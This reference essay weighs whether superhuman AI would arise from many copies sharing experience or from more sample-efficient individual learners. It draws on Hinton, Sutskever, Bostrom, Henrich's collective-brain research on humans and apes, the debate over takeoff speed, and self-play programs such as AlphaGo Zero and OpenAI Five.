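# Would superhuman AI come from scale and shared experience, or from better individual intelligence?

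## The two claims and the meaning of sample efficiency

A person learns to drive in a few dozen hours. A self-driving system needs millions of miles to become usable, but its developer can then copy it to every car in the fleet. The person learns far more from each hour, but the software has far more hours to learn from. Researchers and commentators disagree about which of these facts matters more for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people across most intellectual work.

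According to the scale claim, AI surpasses people mainly through scale advantages, which are the gains a digital system gets from running in many copies, running fast and pooling the experience of all its copies. Each copy may learn no better than before. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) gives a version of this claim in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* A developer can run one model on thousands of machines, give each machine different data and merge what the copies learn. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than one person.

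The individual-capability claim is that AI surpasses people mainly, or only, when a single system learns and reasons better with a given amount of experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the main reason for it in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one situation carries over less well to new ones. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever likens current models to the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has leaned the same way, suggesting that better architectures and learning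 algorithms may matter even more than processing speed and memory, though they are harder to predict.

The two claims are compatible, and some writers have argued for parts of both. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel holds that the collective advantages of AI workers have nothing to do with raw IQ, but he gives his picture of such firms only a 25% chance of being right. He also assumes AI workers that can do almost anything a person can do, and leaves open how AI would reach that level.

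### What sample efficiency measures

Much of the argument depends on the word "efficient", which the two sides apply to different things. In machine learning, sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If a person needs 100 examples to reach some standard and a machine needs 100,000, the machine is one thousandth as sample-efficient as the person. Researchers usually rate machines well below people on this measure. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He doubts that AI's sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years and credits most of the recent progress to more and better data. For driving, he estimates that the gap between machines and people is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more, even after counting a teenager's sixteen years of ordinary physical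 experience.

Running many copies does not change this number. Suppose that 1,000 copies of the machine split the 100,000 examples between them, 100 each, and then share what they learned. Every copy now meets the standard after handling no more examples than the person did, so a single copy viewed alone looks as efficient as a human. The system as a whole still used 100,000 examples, but it finished in about a thousandth of the time one copy would have taken. A copy added the next day looks even more efficient, because it starts with what the others learned and has the skill without having handled any examples.

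The two meanings are easy to confuse. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital networks "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He is describing the transfer of knowledge between copies of a network, and his claim can be true even if the network learns very little from each example.

Sample efficiency also depends on which samples are counted. A program that learns by playing against itself, without any human games, looks infinitely efficient if only outside data count, but extremely wasteful if its own games count too. A fair comparison counts self-made practice for both the program and the human, since chess players also practice alone.

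A learner's prior, meaning what it already knows or assumes before it meets a new task, also affects how many examples it needs. Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people a strong prior for vision and movement, which would explain part of how quickly teenagers learn to drive. He thinks this explanation probably fails for mathematics and programming, because those skills are too recent for natural selection to have shaped them. He infers that people may simply have a better method of learning. The inference is reasonable, but he offers no measurement for it, and evolution could also have supplied general abilities that people use in mathematics.

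Patel points out that even a model with very poor sample efficiency can be profitable, because its developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency becomes a problem when samples are scarce and nobody can collect more in advance, as in a job that regularly involves problems very different from anything in the training data.

### Why digital systems can copy and share what they learn

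A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Copying the weights to a second computer creates a second network that behaves in the same way. Hinton traces this to engineers' basic decision to make software separable from hardware. This separation uses more energy and requires precise fabrication, but it allows the learned knowledge to survive the destruction of any particular computer.

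Sharing works as follows. During training, each copy takes its own batch of data and computes how its weights should change in order to reduce its errors. The training system averages these changes and applies the average to every copy:

new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N

The copies are then identical again, and the round repeats. Averaging makes sense because all the copies have the same structure and started from the same weights, so the millionth weight has the same function in each copy.

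No two brains match in this way. A connection strength that forms part of a skill in one person's brain would be useless in another's, where the neurons and wiring differ. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and dies with it. People can still teach, with a younger learner imitating the outputs of an older one, but Hinton calls this slow and painful. Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Each new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned, whereas a billion copies of a program could synchronise so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom adds that the copies would need to store information in a standard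 format, which the first computer emulations of individual human brains would lack.

Hardware speed overstates how fast a language model thinks. Bostrom compares neurons, which peak at about 200 Hz, with microprocessors at about 2 GHz, a factor of ten million. But a language model needs a vast number of processor operations for every word, which cancels most of that advantage. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt measured GPT-4 in April 2023 at about 370 words a minute, compared with an estimated 380 for human thought. A smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced about 1,200. For 2030 he forecast a model five times as fast as a person, with a range from half human speed to twenty times. He also estimated that an operator could replace 125 ordinary copies with one running 25 times faster, which would cut total output to a fifth.

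Steinhardt, who credits the argument about shared learning to Hinton, then estimated how much a model could learn if its copies shared their learning. A developer with the computing power to train such a model could run about a million copies at human speed. If every copy learned from its users and sent its weight changes to a central server, the model would gain a million days, or roughly 2,500 years, of human-equivalent learning each day.

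A reader of the forecast objected that "human-equivalent" is the wrong word. A person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows one question for months and tries to connect what they know. A chatbot that learns from its conversations answers whatever users ask, and users tend to ask for things they expect it to do well. Even if the number of hours is right, an hour of answering questions may teach much less than an hour of deliberate study, and Steinhardt's calculation doesn't account for that difference.

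A similar qualification applies to Hinton's account of what chatbots know. The copies in that kind of training run divide up text that people have already written, rather than gathering new experience. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thought, one person would need about 38,000 years without sleep to read ten trillion tokens. Parallel copies make it possible to read that much, but the breadth of the chatbots' knowledge is due as much to the very large number of people who wrote the text as to the copies.

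### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book separates three ways in which a mind could exceed the human level, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it does best on tasks that people can break into parts and complete in parallel.
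- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, much as people can do things that are beyond other animals. It need not be faster than a person at ordinary work.

The scale claim concerns speed and collective superintelligence, and the individual-capability claim concerns quality superintelligence. Speed and numbers are far from interchangeable. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would have the answer in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would have it only a little sooner than one. Groups also have to put effort into communication, which a single fast mind avoids.

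The guide's readers debated how much a larger group achieves on hard problems, an old question about human science. One had counted significant advances from four different lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, which he thought cannot absorb most of what researchers produce. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count was informal and the readers did not resolve their disagreement, but under either explanation a thousand times more minds would produce much less than a thousand times more results.

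Bostrom also distinguishes direct reach, the tasks a form of superintelligence can do by itself, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it can do after building something else. The forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough collective of ordinary AI researchers might design a system of higher quality. The two claims could therefore both be right about different stages. The remaining question is which form comes first and how far it gets on its own.

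### Superhistory

The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, describes AI in terms of time. He starts from a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which he takes to show that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. He calls modern AI "Artificial Time", a stock of digested experience far longer than any human life, and says the systems that hold it exist in superhistory.

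Rao's main argument is that people can pass on their conclusions but not the raw experience behind them. Someone who reads his essay gets only what he could understand and write down, and so can never think with two lifetimes of data. Traditions and institutions have the same limit, since everything in them has to pass through individual minds at regular intervals. Machines can pool their raw experience, so a self-driving car belongs, as Rao puts it, to "a hive mind of thousands of car-brains". He adds that people can benefit from some of the experience machines accumulate. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen grew up practising against strong chess programs, and Rao suggests that he was in effect 200 years old as a player, though Rao admits he invented that number.

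The essay also provides grounds for an objection to the scale claim. Rao discounts human experience heavily for repetition. A century in a stable town of 10,000 people is nominally a million years of life, but he guesses that it holds perhaps 230 years of distinct experience, because the inhabitants all live in much the same way. The same discount should apply to machines. Ten thousand cars on the same commuter roads record much the same traffic, and the last thousand may add very little. Rao answers that artificial systems can explore more than people can, because a mistake does not threaten their survival. That is true in a board game or a simulation, but a car on a public road has little more freedom to experiment than a human driver.

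### A learner as good as a person, in many copies

Some writers combine the two claims and see the decisive event as the arrival of a learner that is about as efficient as a person and also has the advantages of scale. Patel raised with Sutskever the idea that copies of one model would learn different jobs across the economy and merge what they learned, which would make the model functionally superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that if a model could learn on the job, today's practice of training in skills one by one would be pointless. Sutskever takes humans as proof that such efficient learning is possible, but he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make this efficiency harder to reproduce.

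A simple model shows how the claims fit together. It is this reference's own illustration and makes no prediction. Over an equal period of time, a fleet of machines is ahead of a person when

N × v × s × q > 1

Here N is the number of copies, v is the speed of each copy relative to a person, s is the share of the experience that all copies can use, and q is sample efficiency relative to a person. In the time a person gathers one year of experience, each copy gathers v years' worth and the fleet gathers N × v. Only the share s of this is useful to every copy, and a copy learns q times as much from each useful year as a person would.

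Take a learner that is a thousand times less efficient than a person (q = 1/1,000), with N = 10,000, v = 5 and s = 0.5. The product is 25, so the fleet is well ahead although every copy in it is a poor learner. It would draw level with the person at 400 copies. Other values change the picture a good deal:

| Situation | N | v | s | q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1/1,000 | 25 |
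| Practice only in real time, as on a road | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/1,000 | 5 |
| Copies mostly repeat one another's experience | 10,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| A far less efficient learner | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.025 |
| One copy that learns as well as a person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A fleet that learns as well as a person | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 25,000 |

Because the factors multiply, ten times as many copies and a tenfold gain in sample efficiency have the same effect on the product. But a developer can get more copies with money and computing power, while a large gain in sample efficiency probably needs a discovery. The last row shows why the combined position appeals to people who doubt that present methods are enough, because a human-level learner could use hardware and methods of sharing that already exist.

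An earlier calculation in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a response to Steinhardt's forecast, uses only the first two factors. It treats the speed of parallel learning as the number of copies multiplied by the speed of each, and sets aside the other technical details, which determine the third and fourth rows of the table.

In the model, experience adds up across copies, but in practice s may fall as N grows. If the world offers only 200 copies' worth of distinct experience, N × s can never exceed 200, however many copies run. Training has a similar limit. Averaging the weight changes from many examples removes noise, but once the average is accurate, further examples in the same round add little. Steinhardt calls this threshold the critical batch size. He expected little efficiency to be lost below it and noted that batches in the millions were already routine in 2023, so the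 limit may be quite far off for large training runs.

It also assumes that the task allows parallel practice. Ten thousand copies can play ten thousand games at once, but they cannot shorten an experiment that takes ten years, and they help little when a system gets only one attempt at an unfamiliar problem. Training also has steps that must run in sequence. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* describes a "latency wall", a speed limit set by the minimum time a network needs to process data and compute its weight changes. Larger models need more of these sequential steps. Running fewer copies at higher speed helps with sequential work, though on Steinhardt's figures it lowers N × v.

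Finally, the product compares amounts of learning, so using it assumes that enough learning will eventually produce the skill. Sutskever's remarks on generalisation suggest that a system's performance might instead level off below the standard on unfamiliar problems. If it did, the system would fall short whether the product was 25 or 25,000. The nine cases test these assumptions.

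## Humans and other apes: individual brains or shared culture

Human evolution is the only known case of a species becoming far more capable than its close relatives, so both sides of the argument about AI cite it. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and humans also have language, science and complex technology. Supporters of the individual-capability claim can attribute these achievements to the better brain, while supporters of the scale claim can answer that a person who grew up alone would invent almost none of them, and that they come from knowledge shared among many people over many generations.

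The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues have developed this answer into the collective-brain hypothesis. They hold that people surpass apes mainly because they copy skilled individuals and so accumulate what earlier people learned. Most improvements come from lucky errors, occasional experiments and new combinations of old ideas, and spread because others copy them. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an invention depends on a particular inventor about as little as a thought depends on a particular neuron. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy and how much their ideas differ. A large, well-connected population should therefore have better technology than a small one even if its members are no cleverer. Henrich told *Nature* in 2013, in an article that the History News Network excerpted, "For producing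 fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart."

### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration. If humans differed from other apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

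| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration, the ability the collective-brain hypothesis depends on. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children then use to learn most of the other abilities that set adults apart from apes.

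They also suggest that the distinctive human ability may instead be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children did better than the apes on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. Humans designed and ran the tests, and the researchers chose social tasks that matter for human culture. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing. The study therefore doesn't show how much of an adult's advantage comes from culture and how much from brain development after the age of two.

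### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of copying to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had a tool kit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians' ancestors also had more tools. At one site there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 3,000 years later, and then bone tools disappear from the record.

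In the model, N learners each try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most of them do worse than that person, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. Average skill then changes in each generation by

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because the best of a thousand attempts usually beats the best of ten. Skill grows only if the number of learners exceeds a critical value:

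N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the population needs about 1,700 learners to keep improving. For an easier skill, with α six times β, it needs about 230. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the harder skill would slowly decline while the easier one kept improving. This fits Henrich's report that stone tools in Tasmania improved somewhat while bone tools disappeared. He estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were potential learners of any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The ratios of eight and six are only illustrations, since Henrich had no measurements of α and β for real skills.

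In the formula, individual ability matters more than Henrich's remark to *Nature* suggests. The gain per generation depends on the logarithm of population size, so ten times as many learners add only 2.3β. The gain also depends directly on copying ability, and the critical population grows exponentially as copying gets worse. A species that copied so badly that α was twenty times β would need about 270 million learners to make any progress. Henrich assumes that copying ability is the same in all human populations, which is reasonable when comparing Tasmania with Australia, but it may be the main difference between humans and chimpanzees.

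### Does population size predict technology?

Islands are a good place to test the hypothesis because researchers can estimate both the size of each population and its contact with others. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and foraging tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted both the tools and the parts in each one. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has sixteen. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people. Islands with small populations generally had fewer and simpler tools.

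A larger sample of 40 farming and herding societies gave a similar result. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. The risk of food shortage did not explain the pattern.

Observational studies can't rule out every other cause, so Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one over 15 rounds of a computer game. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups improved the designs more often, and that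 good designs spread quickly because members copied whatever worked best. The students had not been selected for ability, so group size is the likely cause of the difference. But the experiment covers only minutes of drawing by groups of at most 16 people, so its results may not apply to the history of a whole society.

The experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite. Participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier makers. Flight distance improved over successive generations when they saw one maker's planes, but not when they saw two or four. People working alone improved about as much as those who saw one maker's planes. Participants who saw more makers' planes did see better designs, but the extra examples may have overloaded their working memory, so that they copied less selectively. If so, a larger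 pool of knowledge helps only learners who can pick out the useful parts.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the hypothesis as an account of prehistory. They make three main objections:

- **Copying.** Henrich's model assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. In small societies people often learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations with only parental learning, population size has no effect.
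- **Tasmania.** Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to produce by breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes.
- **Other societies.** Eight studies had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported it. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail.

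Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for parental learning. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. The effect disappears only if people never copy anyone better than their parents, and studies of foragers show that people do learn from successful hunters outside the family. On the failed tests, Henrich and colleagues argue that the relevant population is the people who share information, which can be far larger than the census population of one group.

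The reply on copying is convincing. The argument about shared information is sound in principle, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers can rarely measure how much past groups learned from each other. Henrich and colleagues defer their answer on Tasmania to another paper and say that little depends on this example. The evidence that larger populations have better technology is therefore mixed. The broader claim, that people owe most of their skills to others, does not depend on that evidence. Vaesen and colleagues dispute what makes cultures more or less complex, which is a separate question from whether humans need culture to outperform apes.

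### Sharing depends on individual ability

Chimpanzees also live in groups, and some of their habits pass from one animal to another, but they have accumulated nothing like human technology. Putting more of them in contact would probably make little difference if each animal learned as little from a demonstration as those in the 2007 study did. Copying requires attention, memory and some understanding of what the other individual is trying to do, all of which are properties of a single brain.

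Comparisons across other species also suggest that social learning and individual intelligence go together. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reviews studies of birds and primates in which species with larger relevant brain areas innovate more, use more tools and learn more from each other. He suggests that all three may draw on the same general intelligence. These are correlations, and social learning and intelligence may each increase the other. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich hold that the human brain became exceptionally large partly because useful knowledge to copy favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains then accumulated more knowledge.

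If brains and culture grew together in this way, there is no simple answer to which of them made humans powerful. The essay *Limits to Learning* nevertheless puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none" and credits imitation for the rest of humans' advantage. That claim goes further than the evidence. The essay itself describes humans as genetically adapted to absorb culture and attributes their larger brains to the same process. An inherited ability to learn quickly from others counts as individual capability in this report.

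The archaeological record doesn't settle the question either. Stone tools changed much faster after about 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and one explanation is that human ancestors gained a new mental capacity. But *The acheulean handaxe* points out that dating such a change to about 100,000 years ago is hard to square with signs of modern behaviour at several African sites, which vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later return. A shared practice could disappear and return in this way, but a genetic improvement would be unlikely to. The article finds neither of the two prevailing explanations convincing.

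### What the comparison with apes implies about AI takeoff

Writers on AI use the same history to argue about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which asks how much additional power comes from improving a mind. In a few million years, a short time for evolution, human ancestors developed larger brains of broadly the same design as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if the extra ability had stopped being worth that energy. Yudkowsky infers that returns on better cognition did not diminish sharply over this range. If the same holds for AI, a modest improvement to a system could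 greatly increase what it can do.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the human advantage over chimpanzees is little evidence about whether AI progress will be sudden. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. The human advantage is much smaller on the tasks that chimpanzees were selected for. A simple change may greatly improve an ability that has not been selected for. Evolution also can't plan ahead, and it rewards individuals, who gain much less from passing on knowledge than their group does. But AI developers try to make every system useful, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and to build many intermediate systems before a very powerful one.

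The results from Herrmann and colleagues fit Christiano's argument fairly well. Chimpanzees equalled or beat the children at several tasks with obvious uses in finding food, but fell far behind in the kind of learning that culture requires. A change concentrated in one neglected ability could therefore have had very large effects without similar improvements in the others. But Christiano assumes that developers are pursuing the right abilities. If the tests they train for leave out something important, such as learning from experience on the job, someone could still find a simple change that produces a jump in ability.

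Christiano's argument weakens one reason to expect a sudden gain from better individual minds, but it doesn't show whether the next large gain will come from a better learner or from more sharing.

### Machines copy without loss

Trained networks can be copied exactly, which makes both α and β zero in Henrich's formula, so average skill neither falls nor rises. Exact copying therefore protects a fleet of machines from the gradual losses that Henrich proposed for Tasmania. To improve, however, the copies must try different things, and there must be some way to tell which of them did better. Henrich's model assumes that learners can tell, since they always recognise the most skilled person.

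Variety may be the harder requirement for machines. In the model, progress is faster when learners make different guesses from the same demonstration, because some of those guesses are improvements. Copies of one network have the same weights and will tend to make similar guesses, so a million of them may explore less than a million people would. Developers can give copies different data or instructions, but how much variety this adds depends on the task. Patel relies on Henrich's account when he predicts that companies staffed by AI would innovate quickly.

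The human case thus supports the scale claim on the condition that each learner can use what it receives and sometimes add to it. Sharing can then multiply a fixed ability many times over. Other apes seem to have trouble using what they receive, a problem machines avoid through exact copying. Whether machines can add enough depends on the individual system, and the history of apes and humans doesn't show how capable that system has to be.

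Language models complicate the comparison because, unlike a chimpanzee without a culture, they already inherit human culture through their training text. *Limits to Learning* likens human imitation to this training on text. Developers have already gained much of the benefit of giving a learner access to accumulated knowledge, and they can't gain it again from the same text. Further gains have to come from using that knowledge better or from knowledge the text doesn't contain. Some of what people pass on has never been written down. Henrich describes the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. Small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affected how the arrow flew, and a written list of the steps would leave out much of what an apprentice learned by watching.

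## Go and Dota 2: superhuman play from self-play at scale

Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Inherited culture explains much less of what some game-playing programs achieved, because they started with little more than the rules of a game. They learned by self-play, which means they gathered experience by playing against copies of themselves.

The best-known of these programs date from 2016 to 2019. AlphaGo, built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned partly from human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a successor that used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then generalised the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as AlphaZero. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached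 the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. These programs remain the clearest test of the scale claim because researchers can count how much each one practised.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine a neural network with a tree search, a procedure that tries out possible continuations before each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle with four steps:

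1. The network receives a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. The search simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far and moves it has rarely tried.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result.
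4. Training changes the network's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates move closer to the actual results. The next games use the updated network.

The fourth step reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is the share of the search's visits that went to that move and pₐ is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

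Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries A, finds a strong reply for the opponent and spends most of its remaining simulations on B. If B receives 1,000 of 1,600 visits, training pushes the network's probability for B towards 62.5%. The network will then give B a higher probability in similar positions, so the search can explore that line more deeply.

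The cycle works only if the search sometimes chooses a different move from the one the network ranks first. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which adapts the method to small budgets, warns that searches that use little compute may mostly repeat the network's first choice, producing many positions with little new information. Running more copies of such a program would gain little.

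### Millions of games

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day training run and 29 million in a 40-day run. A professional who played five games a day for forty years would finish about 73,000. By that generous estimate, the three-day run contained about 67 professional lifetimes of play and the 40-day run about 400.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training and ran 1,600 simulations for every move. At 150 moves a game, the three-day run would have involved more than a trillion simulations.

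Parallel play made this possible in days. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play games and 64 to train the network. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. That is 20,000 chip-hours of play, so one chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games. The extra chips made training faster but didn't reduce the number of games the program needed.

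*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that small increases in AlphaGo Zero's training time sometimes produced large improvements, followed by plateaus.

### How much of the strength comes from search?

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, letting it play whichever move it rated highest. The results use Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, set DeepMind's figures beside the ratings of leading professionals:

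| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| Top human professionals | 3,600–3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

On these figures, the network alone would score between 1 and 4 points in 100 games against a top professional. It had trained on 29 million games and still needed search at each move to become superhuman.

The comparison with professionals is rough, because human and machine ratings come from different pools of players and have to be converted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the rating of a version of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations a move at 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174, depending on the assumptions, when the top human player was rated 3,845. The gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with and without search is very large and doesn't depend on that conversion.

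The original AlphaGo shows a similar pattern. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) rates the full system just below 3,000 and the version with only its position-judging network at about 2,200. But search is also weak without good judgement. Crazy Stone, an older program that also used tree search, was rated slightly below 2,000.

Chess gives a more direct comparison of judgement and search. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, though each of AlphaZero's evaluations required far more computation. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which directs the search to the most promising moves. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

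Search therefore partly fits both claims about AI. A copy that considers its options before moving reasons better, which counts as individual capability. It can consider 80,000 positions a second only because the hardware is fast, and speed is a scale advantage. But search doesn't require more copies or more shared experience.

### How much comes from the learning method?

Search also improves training, because the network learns from the moves that search selects. The bare network's rating of 3,055 therefore includes the benefit of search during training. Liu and Wang tried to remove this benefit too with QZero, a program that chooses moves from its network's output and learns from the results. It stores up to 300 million past positions and reuses them in training.

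QZero trained for five months on seven ordinary graphics processors, one for playing and six for learning. It reached amateur 5-dan on an online Go server, which Liu and Wang equate to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo was far stronger with search.

The gap of about 1,000 points between QZero and AlphaGo Zero's bare network doesn't measure what search adds to training, because AlphaGo Zero also had a deeper network and vastly more hardware, and QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it. The experiment shows that self-play can produce a strong amateur without search. Liu and Wang consider it indisputable that learning without search uses data more efficiently, but they leave open which approach makes better use of computing power.

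Better methods also improved DeepMind's AlphaGo programs. The AlphaGo that beat Lee played on 48 of Google's chips, while AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0 using four. Silver and Hassabis credit the new algorithm for most of the gain in power and efficiency. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two and evaluated positions directly instead of playing out fast random games.

AlphaGo Zero learned "from scratch" with the help of some built-in assumptions that suit Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so each position gave it eight training examples. Its type of network was also built on the assumption that a local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board. AlphaZero did without the eightfold copying and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so the symmetry assumption was convenient but not essential.

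### OpenAI Five and parallel practice

Dota 2 is much harder to simulate than Go. Two teams of five players control characters called heroes and try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and most of the map is hidden. The program OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it mainly by scaling up an existing method, and it used no tree search (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

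Thousands of machines ran games and sent the results to a central pool of graphics processors. The processors averaged their weight changes to update a single network, as Hinton describes. A copy of that network controlled each of the five heroes on a team. The copies played against the latest version of themselves in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. At the peak, each weight update used 2.9 million timesteps, each covering about an eighth of a second of play.

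OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, or 250 years per day of training. The paper's other figures imply a total of roughly 30,000 to 90,000 years. By April 2019 the system had produced about 220,000 versions of the network, with 32 updates per version and 1 to 3 million timesteps per update.

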